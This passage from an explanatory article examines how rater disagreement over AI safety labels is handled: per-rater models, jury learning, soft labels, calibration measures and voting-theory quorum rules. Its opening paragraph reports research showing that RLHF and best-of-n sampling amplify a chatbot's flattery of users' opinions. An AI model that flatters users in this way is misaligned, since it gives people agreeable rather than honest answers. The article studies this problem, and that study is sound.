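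Developers can produce the same amplification without further training by sampling several replies and returning the one with the highest reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses both training and sampling, using flattery of the user's opinions as its example, and treats each as a shift towards high-reward replies. Suppose a chatbot writes two kinds of reply equally often, and the reward model always scores one kind slightly higher. The best of four samples is then of that kind 94% of the time, even if raters preferred it only narrowly. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) adds that agents use reward models to guide many steps of a plan, so the smaller group's preference can be overridden at every step.

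### Whose labels does the majority leave out?

The first broad measurements came from older datasets that didn't involve chatbots. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) used kappa scores to measure each rater's agreement with the majority label on eight tasks. Scores were below 0.3 for 27 of the 82 raters who judged whether a post expressed disgust, and for more than 450 of the 1,481 who judged whether a text was positive or negative.

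Some of those raters may have been careless. The researchers looked for group differences in the sentiment data, which recorded raters' demographics. Agreement with the majority label averaged 0.42 for White raters and 0.37 for Black raters, a significant difference. Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant. The racial gap was small compared with the standard deviation within each group, which was about 0.26. As in DICES, a rater's group is a weak predictor of how well the majority label represents that person.

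In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs* (2024), Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant studied safety labels from demographically diverse raters. They found that the labels contradict each other and that the usual ways of combining them don't remove the contradictions. Combining labels also erased differences between groups defined by several traits at once. Using measures from welfare economics to assess how well each group fares under a decision, they found that minority groups were at a relative disadvantage.

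When combined labels match some groups' judgments better than others', a model trained on them can repeat that gap on new text. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues trained a standard classifier on toxicity ratings from 0 to 4 and compared its predictions with individual raters' scores. The predictions were off by an average of 0.87 points for White raters, 0.83 for Asian raters and 1.12 for Black raters.

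### Predicting each rater separately

If the dataset records who gave each label, a developer can train a model to predict every rater's answer and decide later how to combine the predictions. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) used a language model with a separate final layer, or output head, for each rater. All the heads share the layers below, so a rater's head also benefits from text that only other people labelled.

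They tested it on 27,665 social media posts that 18 people had labelled for hate speech, with about three labels per post. At test time they took the majority vote of the 18 predictions. This gave an F1 of 59.5 (out of 100) against the majority labels, compared with 57.3 for a model trained on those labels directly. But recall fell from 68.8% to 60.0%, which a safety team might consider a bad trade. One of the missed posts said that it was fine to be a Nazi, and all of that post's raters had flagged it.

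The spread of the heads' predictions matched the raters' actual disagreement more closely than two standard measures of a model's uncertainty did. An operator could use that spread to send contested posts to a human moderator. If the operator instead takes the majority vote of the heads, the larger group again determines the result.

Each head needs plenty of labels from its rater. The hate-speech raters labelled an average of about 4,800 posts each. A set of emotion labels came from 82 raters, some of whom gave fewer than 100, and there the method beat the standard model on only two of six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 raters with more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four of the six, though most of the differences were within the variation between runs. The emotions were also rare, so some heads had no positive examples.

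Sharing the lower layers seems to be essential. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues got an F1 of only 53.5 when they trained a completely separate model for each rater. *Perspectives in Play* (Muscato, Passaro and colleagues, 2025) tested separate models on the same posts with two newer setups, and neither beat the model trained on majority labels. In both setups, the separate models had 91.49% accuracy and a macro F1 of 47.77, the scores a model would get on this test by never flagging anything.

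### Choosing a jury

Gordon and colleagues also predict how individual raters would score a comment, but they let the operator choose which kinds of raters count. The operator specifies a jury of 12, for example six women and six men with a set racial mix. The system draws matching raters from the dataset, predicts each one's score for the comment, and averages the scores. It repeats this with many juries of the same composition and reports a typical result. The jury can vary with the subject, so that more women judge comments about women. The system can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a verdict.

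Jury learning needs the raters' identities and their demographic details. With both, the average error in predicting an individual rater's score fell from 0.90 to 0.61, and the error for Black raters fell from 1.12 to 0.65. With only the demographic details, the average error was 0.81, so most of the improvement came from knowing who the rater was. On 550 comments with ten raters each, the error in predicting a whole jury's average score also fell, from 0.41 to 0.27.

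Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 usable juries contained 2.9 times as many non-White members and 31.5 times as many non-binary members as the dataset's raters. Using these juries changed the classifier's decision on 14% of comments, so the choice of raters matters in practice, but the result doesn't show that the new decisions were better. Jury design also leaves the choice of raters to whoever operates the system, and letting the larger group or anyone else prevail needs a separate justification.

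### When nobody recorded the raters

Many datasets contain neither identities nor demographics. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model for this situation that gives each output a range of scores instead of a single one. In one version, the model predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each output, and the probability that A beats B is

Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ converts a standardised difference into a probability. The standard deviation should be large for an output that some raters like and others dislike. A second version, called categorical, predicts a probability for each of several possible scores. A cautious developer can then rank outputs by the low end of the range, so that an output has to be acceptable to nearly everyone.

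The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, where some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. They hid this difference from the model, then gave it prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, each paired with a safe reply and a harmful one.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
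| Standard, all data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Categorical, average score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, lowest 1% of scores | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came entirely from the cautious ranking, since the categorical model did worse than the standard one when the researchers used its average score. The two groups in this test also had different instructions, and raters who follow the same instructions but hold different values may leave a weaker pattern in the data. Ranking by the lowest scores gives any group that is strict enough something close to a veto, even one that is strict because it misread the task.

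### Giving the smaller group more weight

If a developer knows only which group each label came from, the simplest correction is to give the smaller group's labels more weight. With an 80-to-20 split, a weight of 4 for each of the smaller group's labels gives the two groups equal total weight. This reduces precision because a few labels have a large influence. By the usual formula for weighted samples, 1,000 labels weighted this way give about as much precision as 640 equally weighted ones. The weighting also multiplies the effect of any mistakes among the smaller group's labels, as extra weight does for rare unsafe outputs.

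Several recent methods change the training objective instead of the weights:

- *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) builds on a method that trains the model for whichever group is worst off, so a group's size no longer matters.
- *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) adds constraints while training the reward model, for example that it should predict every group's preferences about equally well. A model could satisfy that constraint by getting worse for the larger group.
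- *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) judges each reply relative to the rewards of its own preference group, so the larger group's rewards don't set the standard for everyone.

*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* separates reward learning by group, so that training doesn't average the smaller group's preferences into the larger group's.

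### Is a rare view a mistake?

All these methods protect unusual labels, some of which are wrong. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem. It adapts a general reward model to raters from one country at a time, using data from seven countries, including Chile, Israel and Australia. When a country's raters disagree with the general model, they may have a distinctive preference or have made an error. Oh and colleagues argue that error becomes the more likely explanation as the disagreement grows.

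Their method first drops most of the comparisons where the general model already predicts the choice of the country's raters, because they add little information about the country. Of the rest, it gives less weight to those where the model's prediction is furthest from the raters' choice. In the basic version, a comparison gets a weight of 0.67 if the general model gives the raters' preferred reply a 40% chance of winning, and 0.11 if it gives that reply a 10% chance.

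With one general model, accuracy on the countries' own preferences averaged 63.4%, compared with 62.1% after ordinary training on all of a country's data. The largest gain, nearly 7 points, was in Mexico. With a larger and newer general model, the best average was 63.0%, practically the same as the 62.9% from ordinary training. Keeping only the disagreements, without lowering the weight of the large ones, did much worse with both models. That could mean large disagreements are often errors, but a model trained only on disagreements also isn't trained on the many cases where the country and the general model agree.

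The weighting made the model worse at predicting the views it was supposed to represent. On comparisons where a country's raters disagreed with the first general model, a model with ordinary training predicted their choice 27.4% of the time, and one trained with the weights alone did so only 18.2% of the time. Oh and colleagues regard a low score here as a possible sign of balance, because a very high one might mean that the model had become biased. But that interpretation assumes that the general model is a good guide to which preferences are excessive. They say they don't assume that the general model is correct, yet their formula uses it as the standard of what is plausible.

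Evidence from the raters would be more informative. If several people in Chile independently reject the same kind of reply, random error is unlikely to be the reason. But the weights depend only on the general model's scores, so the method discounts a judgment that many Chileans share as heavily as one person's careless click.

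## Do soft labels give better safety models, and by what measure?

A soft label needs only the vote count, so it works with many more datasets than methods that predict raters separately or give a smaller group more weight, which require knowing who gave each label. Findings conflict on how much soft labels help, mainly because researchers score models in different ways.

### Three ways to score a model

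Accuracy against the majority label counts how often a guard model's verdict matches the raters' vote. It ignores the probability behind the verdict. To compare that probability with the raters' proportions, researchers need a distance between two distributions, such as the total variation distance:

TV(p, q) = ½ · Σ |p_k − q_k|

Here p_k is the share of raters who chose label *k*, and q_k is the model's probability for that label. With two labels, the distance is the gap between the share of raters who chose "unsafe" and the model's probability of "unsafe". If 60% of raters would flag the reply about household cleaners and the model gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.95, the distance is 0.35. Some studies instead use the KL divergence, which penalizes confident mismatches more heavily, or the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences (0.245 in this example).

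A developer may also want to know which outputs divide people, for instance to send those to a human moderator. Entropy measures how divided the raters are:

H(p) = −Σ p_k · log₂ p_k

With two labels, entropy is 0 when all raters agree, 0.97 for a 60-to-40 split and 1 for an even split. The same formula measures how uncertain the model is. The entropy correlation compares the model's uncertainty with the raters' disagreement across many outputs. It is close to 1 if the model is most uncertain where raters are most divided, and close to 0 if its uncertainty is unrelated to their disagreement.

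The table shows two imaginary models that both match the majority label on every output.

| Output | Raters who would flag it | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb recipe | 100% | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Crude insult | 80% | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Reply about cleaners | 60% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Average distance from the raters | | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Entropy correlation | | None | 0.97 |

Model A's predictions are slightly closer to the raters' proportions, but they are equally uncertain for every output, so they can't be used to find the disputed reply. Model B's predictions are overconfident but rank the outputs correctly.

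### Why the usual calibration error can mislead

Researchers usually check a model's probabilities with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, meaning the probability of the model's most likely label, and compare each bin's average confidence with the fraction of its predictions that match the majority label. With n_b of the N predictions in bin *b*,

error = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

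*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) considers a model that always gives the raters' exact proportions. On outputs that 60% of raters would flag, its confidence is 0.6, but its verdict matches the majority label every time. Its calibration error, the gap between confidence and accuracy, is therefore 0.4. The model could remove this error only by giving a confidence of 1 on outputs that 40% of raters would not flag.

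They tested this on part of ChaosNLI, a set of language inference questions with a hundred votes each. The perfect model had a calibration error of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of RoBERTa, a language model they had trained in the ordinary way. Adjusting RoBERTa's temperature cut its calibration error to 0.03 but reduced its average distance from the raters' proportions only from 0.26 to 0.22. After the adjustment, fewer predictions were badly wrong, but fewer matched the raters almost exactly.

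The perfect model's error is the average share of raters in the minority. It is large here because ChaosNLI selected puzzles that had already divided people. In a safety dataset where raters agree on 90% of outputs and split 60 to 40 on the rest, this error would be only 0.04. The usual error is the right measure for an operator who wants to know how often the model's verdict will match a majority label, but it misleads people who read it as a check on how many raters would call an output unsafe.

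### How many people would agree with the decision?

A guard model has to block an output or let it through, so even if it perfectly matches the raters' proportions, an operator still doesn't know how people will receive its decisions. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) therefore estimate what share of raters would agree with each decision.

They want to count stable opinions and leave out slips. A rater's "primary label" is the one that person would give most often if they labelled the same item many times with no memory of earlier answers. Let *f* be the probability that a recorded label differs from it. When someone labels an item twice, the two labels conflict if exactly one of them is a slip, so the rate of self-contradiction is

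r = 2f · (1 − f), which gives f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

If raters contradict themselves on 18% of repeated items, *f* is 0.1. With two labels, the corrected unsafe share is

p* = (p − f) / (1 − 2f)

with results below 0 set to 0 and results above 1 set to 1. A recorded share of 0.6 becomes 0.625, while 0.05 becomes 0, because slips alone would produce that much dissent. The researchers then draw at least ten labels per item from the corrected shares and score the model's decision against each of them.

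Models reportedly reach a ROC AUC of 0.95 on Jigsaw's toxic comments. ROC AUC is the probability that a model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. After the correction, a model that always gave the majority label would reach only 0.73. Some of the drop may occur because the first figure uses graded scores and the second uses yes-or-no answers, which can't rank comments that get the same answer. But if people's stable opinions split 60 to 40, either decision goes against at least 40% of them, whatever labels the model was trained on.

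The correction removes only mistakes that a rater makes inconsistently. A rater who always judges the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply would count as having a stable opinion. If a dataset has no repeated labels, Gordon and colleagues estimate slips by predicting each rater's labels from those of similar raters, but then an opinion that no other rater shares looks like a slip.

### What three votes can record

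With the usual three raters per output, a soft label can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. If 60% of the rater pool would flag the reply about cleaners, three raters will all agree 28% of the time, which makes the soft label identical to a hard one. The soft label's standard error is √(p(1 − p)/3), where p is the share of the pool that would flag the reply, or 0.28 in this case.

These errors largely average out in training, but they cause more trouble in a test set. A model that predicted the true share of 0.6 would still differ from the vote share of three raters by 0.23 on average, so researchers can't compare distances between datasets with different panel sizes. Small panels also understate disagreement. The pool's entropy here is 0.97, but the average entropy is 0.66 for three votes and 0.89 for ten.

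### Similar accuracy, different probabilities

The cyberbullying study by Bisharat and colleagues shows how much an accuracy score can leave out. Five Mechanical Turk workers rated each of 106,618 Instagram comments as not cyberbullying or as mild, moderate or severe cyberbullying. At least three of the five saw cyberbullying in 11,310 comments, and in 9,553 of those, one severity level got more votes than any other. The main experiments use these 9,553, and all five raters chose the same level for only 4.1% of them.

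The raters had a rubric with examples, so unclear instructions probably don't explain most of the disagreement. But the 4.1% applies to how raters graded comments that most of them considered bullying. Agreement was higher across the whole dataset, where most comments were harmless. A safety team that collects only "safe" or "unsafe" labels would also see less disagreement.

The accuracy comparison covered eleven models, and the five best had F1 scores between 0.68 and 0.70. The next table compares four training targets by F1 and by Brier score, where lower is better. For every comment, label smoothing moves the same small amount of probability from the majority label to the other levels. The third method moves most of that probability to neighbouring levels, so a comment labelled "mild" gets more probability on "moderate" than on "severe".

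| Training target | F1 against the majority label | Brier score | Brier score after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.685 | 0.294 | 0.144 |
| Majority label with smoothing | 0.690 | 0.271 | 0.143 |
| Majority label spread to neighbouring levels | 0.695 | 0.167 | 0.143 |
| Raters' proportions | 0.696 | 0.155 | 0.137 |

Training on the raters' proportions nearly halved the Brier score but barely changed F1. Spreading the majority label to neighbouring levels did almost as well, even though it used no information about how raters split on each comment.

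Adjusting the majority-trained model after training, as described earlier, removed most of the remaining difference. The researchers estimate that the lowest possible Brier score is 0.069 rather than 0, because five votes are only a sample of opinion. They measured how much of the gap between 0.294 and 0.069 each adjustment closed. Fitting one temperature to the majority labels closed 50%. Fitting a 12-parameter formula, which recombines the model's three probabilities, to the raters' proportions closed 67%. Training on the proportions as well brought the total to 70%.

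The 12-parameter formula worked equally well when the researchers fitted it to one rater's label per comment, because fitting it requires estimating only 12 numbers from thousands of comments. A developer with one label per output could make this correction without paying for larger panels.

The results on two other datasets were less clear. On EPIC, where people judged whether texts were ironic, a temperature adjustment closed 63% of the gap and the longer formula did not improve on it. On ConvAbuse, which has five levels of abuse, the temperature closed 27%, the formula 22%, and training on the proportions 32%. Adjustment again accounted for most of the improvement, but even training on the proportions left about two thirds of the gap.

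Soft labels also brought no clear benefit on the 487 comments with the majority label "severe", which are the ones a moderator most needs to catch. After adjustment, the majority-trained model had a slightly lower Brier score on these comments in six of ten test splits.

The better probabilities also did not show which comments divided people. When the researchers used the model's entropy to detect disputed comments, the ROC AUC was 0.54, barely above chance. The entropy correlation was 0.12 for the model trained on proportions and 0.14 after adjustment. They also simulated a system that passes the hardest 30% of comments to human moderators. Accuracy on the rest was 77.0% when comments were selected by the model's confidence, and only 77.2% when the raters' actual entropy was used as well. But accuracy here means agreement with the majority label, so sending a moderator a comment that split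 raters three to two does not improve the score if the model already predicted the majority label.

### Both groups gain, but the gap stays

EPIC also records whether each rater is a man or a woman. The two groups called almost the same share of texts ironic, 32% and 30%, but their majority labels differed on 26% of texts. Bisharat and colleagues scored each model against the men's and the women's proportions separately.

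| Model | Brier score, men's labels | Brier score, women's labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on majority labels | 0.283 | 0.318 | 0.035 |
| The same model after adjustment | 0.212 | 0.249 | 0.037 |
| Trained on raters' proportions | 0.205 | 0.244 | 0.038 |

Both groups gained, mostly from the adjustment, and the gap between them hardly changed. A single model gives one set of probabilities per text, so it can't match both men and women where they disagree. Closing the gap would take something like the per-rater models of the previous section. The gap may also partly reflect sampling, since a group with fewer labels, or more scattered ones, is harder for any model to match. These results are also for irony, which is a much less consequential judgment than safety.

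### Accuracy on disputed posts

Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, tested soft labels on HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts, each labelled by three raters as hate speech, offensive or normal. They trained three versions of the language model BERT and compared their accuracy on unanimous and disputed posts. They also measured how confident the models were in their wrong answers on posts that raters had called hateful or offensive, but never normal.

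| Training method | Accuracy, unanimous posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
| Separate output head for each rater | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Accuracy is about 22 points lower on disputed posts whether models are trained on majority labels or soft labels. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the labels and that developers have to fix it when collecting them, for example by replacing the choice between "hateful" and "offensive" with a scale of harm.

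The labels are certainly part of the problem, but this test had little chance of showing a benefit from soft labels. It scores disputed posts against the majority of three raters, and that majority is unreliable exactly when they split. Take a binary label, and suppose a fraction *p* of the pool would choose "unsafe". Among panels that split two to one, the probability that "unsafe" won is

3p²(1 − p) / [ 3p²(1 − p) + 3p(1 − p)² ] = p

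If *p* is 0.6, a model that always gave the pool's preferred label would be counted wrong on 40% of the split votes. HateXplain has three labels, so the formula doesn't apply exactly, but 58% may be close to the best possible score.

Soft labels made the model less confident in its errors. That helps an operator only if the model is still more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, but the comparison covers only errors.

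HateXplain's raters also marked the words that justified their labels, which offers some evidence on whether they disagreed because one of them misread the post. The words marked by pairs of raters who chose different labels had an average overlap of 0.59, compared with 0.57 for pairs who chose the same label. Raters who disagreed were therefore usually looking at the same words. But two people can mark the same slur even if only one of them has noticed that the writer is quoting it. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate different standards from mistakes with three raters per post and no information about who the raters are.

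### Do the votes matter, or only the softness?

In work first released in November 2025, Singh and colleagues argue that when raters legitimately disagree, the proportion choosing each label is the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one. They compared soft and majority labels on ChaosNLI, on politeness ratings, and on a selection of CIFAR-10H images, many of them disputed. Soft labels raised accuracy on ChaosNLI from 51.8% to 55.3% and made no significant difference on the other two.

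The match to the raters' proportions improved on all three datasets. The paper reports an average reduction in KL divergence of 32%, but its results table shows that figure only for the images. The reductions were 13% on ChaosNLI and 16% on politeness, so the average is 20%. Entropy correlation also rose on all three datasets, for example from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI. None of the datasets concerns safety, and the argument for matching the raters' proportions holds only as far as their disagreement is legitimate. In DICES, those proportions also include votes from raters who judged the wrong part of the conversation.

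These results don't show whether the model learned from the votes or merely benefited from a less extreme target. *Capture Human Disagreement Distributions by Calibrated Networks for Natural Language Inference* (2022) found that label smoothing or a temperature adjustment could match earlier methods, which suggested that developers could avoid the cost of collecting many votes.

Kohli tested this by using label smoothing as a control. With K labels and a smoothing strength α, the target for each label is

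target = (1 − α) · (1 for the majority label, 0 for the others) + α/K

With two labels and a smoothing strength of α = 0.2, every "unsafe" label becomes 0.9, both for the bomb recipe and for the reply about cleaners. Kohli trained models on ChaosNLI with five smoothing strengths and compared them with models trained on the proportions of all hundred votes.

| Training target | KL divergence (lower is better) | Entropy correlation |
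|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 0.226 | 0.487 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.2 | 0.175 | 0.483 |
| Smoothing, α = 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.446 |
| Soft labels from 100 votes | 0.136 | 0.643 |

Smoothing with α = 0.2 gave 57% of the soft labels' improvement in KL divergence without requiring extra votes. It did not improve entropy correlation, because a target that is equally soft for every item doesn't show which items divide people. Heavy smoothing had lower divergence than soft labels on the most disputed third of the puzzles (0.143 versus 0.167), but more than twice the divergence of soft labels on the clearest third.

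Kohli also trained on 80 raters' votes and tested against the other 20, in case soft-label models had done well because the same raters supplied the training and test votes. With separate raters, the entropy correlation was 0.58 with soft labels and at most 0.42 with smoothing.

### How many raters does a soft label need?

Whether soft labels give better safety models depends on the measure, as Kohli's results for small panels showed earlier. The table gives the share of the full vote set's improvement over majority labels that each panel size achieved. The full set was 100 votes on ChaosNLI and 58 on DICES.

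| Votes per item | ChaosNLI, KL divergence | ChaosNLI, entropy correlation | DICES, KL divergence | DICES, entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% | 90% | 62% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% | 96% | 83% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% | 97% | 90% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% | 98% | 93% |

On ChaosNLI, about ten raters are enough to match the label proportions, and identifying disputed items takes 20 to 50. A few votes give a fair estimate of how popular the leading label is, but a poor one of how divided people are. The entropy of three votes correlated at only 0.44 with the entropy of all 100 votes, compared with 0.85 for 20 votes.

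Adding a small constant to each label's count can partly make up for having few votes. With two labels and a constant of one half, three unanimous votes give a label a probability of 0.875 instead of 1. On ChaosNLI, adding a constant brought the KL divergence with ten votes to 0.137, almost the same as with a hundred votes, but it didn't help noticeably with three.

The DICES result is the most relevant to safety, and it is encouraging for developers with small panels. Three votes per conversation raised the entropy correlation from 0.44 to 0.65, and all 58 votes raised it to 0.77. Kohli calls this test exploratory. It had no smoothing control, so smoothing might have produced some of the improvement in KL divergence without extra votes. The dataset was also small, and 83.5% of its conversations had the same majority label.

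These correlations are much higher than the 0.12 in the cyberbullying study. This may be partly because Bisharat and colleagues tested against only five votes per comment, which lowers any model's score. A model may also have fewer clues about what will divide people when all the comments are bullying and the labels grade their severity.

### Soft and graded labels in use

Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores online comments for toxicity, was trained on soft labels. If three of ten raters called a comment toxic, the training target was 0.3. Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments, records toxicity the same way. A model trained on these labels predicts what share of people would call a comment toxic, not how harmful the comment is. A mild insult that everyone recognises can therefore score higher than a coded threat that few raters understand.

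Jigsaw stopped taking new requests after February and will close the service after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw cites advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeAtlas-VL*, use graded labels instead. Their dataset has 1.5 million training examples made of images, requests about images, and chatbot responses. Each has one of five levels: safe core, safe-leaning disputed, boundary uncertain, unsafe-leaning disputed and unsafe core. For requests and responses, the levels come from three existing guard models. One model has three possible verdicts and the other two have two each, which makes 12 combinations. The researchers sorted these combinations into the five levels by how often content with each combination was unsafe in two earlier datasets. Only unanimous verdicts lead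 to a "core" level.

The middle levels record disagreement between three models, which may not reflect how people would split. If all three models miss the same coded insult, it is labeled "safe core".

The training targets aren't vote fractions either. The researchers spread each label over the neighbouring levels along a bell curve, as in the third row of the cyberbullying comparison. With a width of one level, for example, an item labelled "boundary uncertain" gets 40% on that level, 24% on each neighbour and 5% on each extreme. From the model's probabilities for the five levels they calculate a risk score from 0 to 100:

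score = 100 · (average level − 1) / 4

The study's largest guard model had an average F1 of 81.2% over 11 outside tests, compared with 76.8% for the best other model that could be evaluated on all 11. The size of the dataset probably contributed to that lead, and choosing a decision threshold for each test may have too. Comparisons within the study are better evidence about the labels. Training on five levels instead of two gave the largest gain of the changes tested, and spreading the labels over neighbouring levels gave a smaller one, at all three model sizes.

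Wang and colleagues also checked the levels against the judgments of five raters on 600 items. The raters' most common choice matched the dataset's label 52.5% of the time and the trained model's prediction 59.8% of the time, so training seems to have averaged out some of the three guard models' errors. The risk scores are reliable only for large differences. When two items' scores were at least 50 points apart, people agreed about which was riskier in 97% of pairs, but when the scores were less than 5 points apart, they agreed in only 34% and often called the pair a tie.

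## When is the majority a justified way to decide a safety label?

Even with a risk score or a soft label, someone must decide how many raters must flag an output for it to count as unsafe. Developers usually require more than half, and two arguments can justify that threshold. One is that a majority vote gives the correct answer to a factual question, such as whether a reply breaks a written ban on instructions for making poisons. The other is that a majority vote is a fair way to settle a question with no factual answer, such as how explicit a reply about sex may be.

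A vote meant to find facts needs accurate raters, whoever they are, while one meant to be fair needs raters who are entitled to a say. In the book chapter *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann note that such theorems assume one option is objectively correct, so Condorcet's theorem can't justify a vote on a question with no correct answer.

### When the majority label is the most likely truth

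Suppose a correct label exists and safe and unsafe outputs are equally common. Each rater is right with the same probability *a*, above one half, on both kinds of output, and raters err independently. If *k* of *m* raters flag an output, Bayes' rule gives

odds that the output is unsafe = [ a / (1 − a) ]^(k − (m − k))

Each flag multiplies the odds by a / (1 − a), and each "safe" label divides them by the same amount. The odds therefore exceed 1 exactly when flags outnumber "safe" labels, so the majority label is more likely to be correct. Under these conditions, no other rule is right more often, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

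Nitzan and Paroush (1984), in *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of Correct Decision*, worked out the best rule when raters differ in accuracy, one label is more common, or one kind of mistake is worse. Let *x_i* be +1 if rater *i* flags the output and −1 if not. The rule labels the output unsafe when this score is above zero:

score = Σ ln[ a_i / (1 − a_i) ] · x_i + ln(prior odds of unsafe) + ln(cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm)

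The simple majority is the best rule if all raters are equally accurate and the harm of a miss relative to a false alarm offsets the prior odds that an output is unsafe. If 5% of outputs are unsafe, the prior odds are 1 to 19, so the two cancel when a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A developer can therefore be right to use the majority when unsafe outputs are rare, but only if misses are bad enough to offset the rarity.

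Under the best rule, a single rater can sometimes outweigh the majority. A rater who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. If the last two terms cancel, the more accurate rater's label should prevail even when up to five of the less accurate raters disagree.

The raters can also be too inaccurate for their votes to change the best label. Suppose three raters are each right 70% of the time, 5% of outputs are unsafe, and both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Even an output that all three flag has only a 40% chance of being unsafe, so the most accurate policy would be to label everything safe without asking them.

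### How many flags should be enough?

Nitzan and Paroush assume that each rater is equally accurate on safe and unsafe outputs. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, allow these two accuracies, specificity and sensitivity, to differ. If the raters are equally able, the best rule is a quorum rule, which labels an output unsafe when enough raters flag it. Bayes' rule gives the number of flags required.

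Let *u* be the fraction of all outputs that are truly unsafe, *s* the raters' sensitivity and *c* their specificity. After *k* flags from *m* independent raters,

odds that the output is unsafe = [ u / (1 − u) ] · [ s / (1 − c) ]^k · [ (1 − s) / c ]^(m − k)

If a miss costs M and a false alarm costs F, "unsafe" is the cheaper label when these odds are above F/M. Taking logarithms and solving for *k* gives

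k > [ ln((1 − u)/u) + ln(F/M) + m · ln(c/(1 − s)) ] / [ ln(s/(1 − c)) + ln(c/(1 − s)) ]

Suppose that 5% of outputs are unsafe and that five raters each have a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95. Each flag multiplies the odds that an output is unsafe by 16, and each "safe" label divides them by 4.75. If misses and false alarms have equal costs, the threshold is (2.94 + 0 + 7.79) / 4.33 = 2.48, so an output needs three flags to be labeled unsafe. If a miss costs ten times as much as a false alarm, ln(F/M) is −2.30 and the threshold falls to 1.95, so two flags are enough.

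| Flags from five raters | Unsafe share of the panel | Probability that the output is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.002% |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.4 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 91% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 99.9% |
| 5 | 1 | over 99.9% |

The unsafe share therefore differs from the probability of harm, which also depends on how common unsafe outputs are. If they made up 0.5% of outputs instead of 5%, an output with three flags would have a 48% chance of being unsafe, and the quorum would rise to four if both kinds of error were equally bad.

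The next table shows the results of applying each quorum to 100,000 outputs, 5,000 of them unsafe. The last two columns express the total harm from errors as an equivalent number of false alarms.

| Flags required | Unsafe outputs missed | Safe outputs flagged | Cost if both mistakes are equally bad | Cost if a miss is ten times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 290 | 110 | 400 | 3,000 |
| 2 | 34 | 2,146 | 2,200 | 2,500 |
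| 1 | 2 | 21,491 | 21,500 | 21,500 |

A developer who labels an output unsafe whenever at least one rater flags it catches nearly all unsafe outputs but mislabels more than a fifth of the safe ones. That rule is best only if missing an unsafe output is about 600 times as bad as a false alarm. This could be true of instructions for a biological weapon, but it is hard to believe of a crude joke, so requiring the same number of flags across a whole dataset is unlikely to suit every kind of harm.

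The best quorum also depends on the size of the panel, a point that Nitzan and Paroush develop in *Are qualified majority rules special?* (1984). With three of the same raters, requiring two flags is best when a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and it remains best until a miss is 27 times as bad. So for the usual panel of three, the majority is often the right quorum even when misses are considerably worse than false alarms.

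To use the formula, a developer has to estimate sensitivity, specificity and the base rate, for example from a random sample that experts have labelled. PLAT chooses a cutoff without this information, but it can't account for how harmful each kind of error is. If raters tend to make the same errors, each extra flag is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

A badly chosen quorum can also give raters a reason to misreport. Suppose misses are ten times as bad as false alarms, the developer still requires three flags, and the raters know this and want the best overall result. A rater's vote changes the result only if the other four split two to two. In that case, if the rater thinks the output is safe, two of the five honest judgments are flags, which implies an 11% risk that the output is unsafe. That risk is high enough to justify blocking the output when misses are ten times as bad, so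 the rater should flag it despite considering it safe. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that honest voting is rational under a quorum rule only if no other quorum would give a better expected result. Paid raters who never learn the rule have no such reason to misreport, but experts who sit on the same panel for months might.

### May's theorem and what it assumes

For questions without a correct answer, the best-known argument for majority voting comes from May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. May considered a vote between two options and set four conditions:

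- **Universal domain:** the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- **Anonymity:** the result depends on how many people chose each option, and exchanging two people's votes changes nothing.
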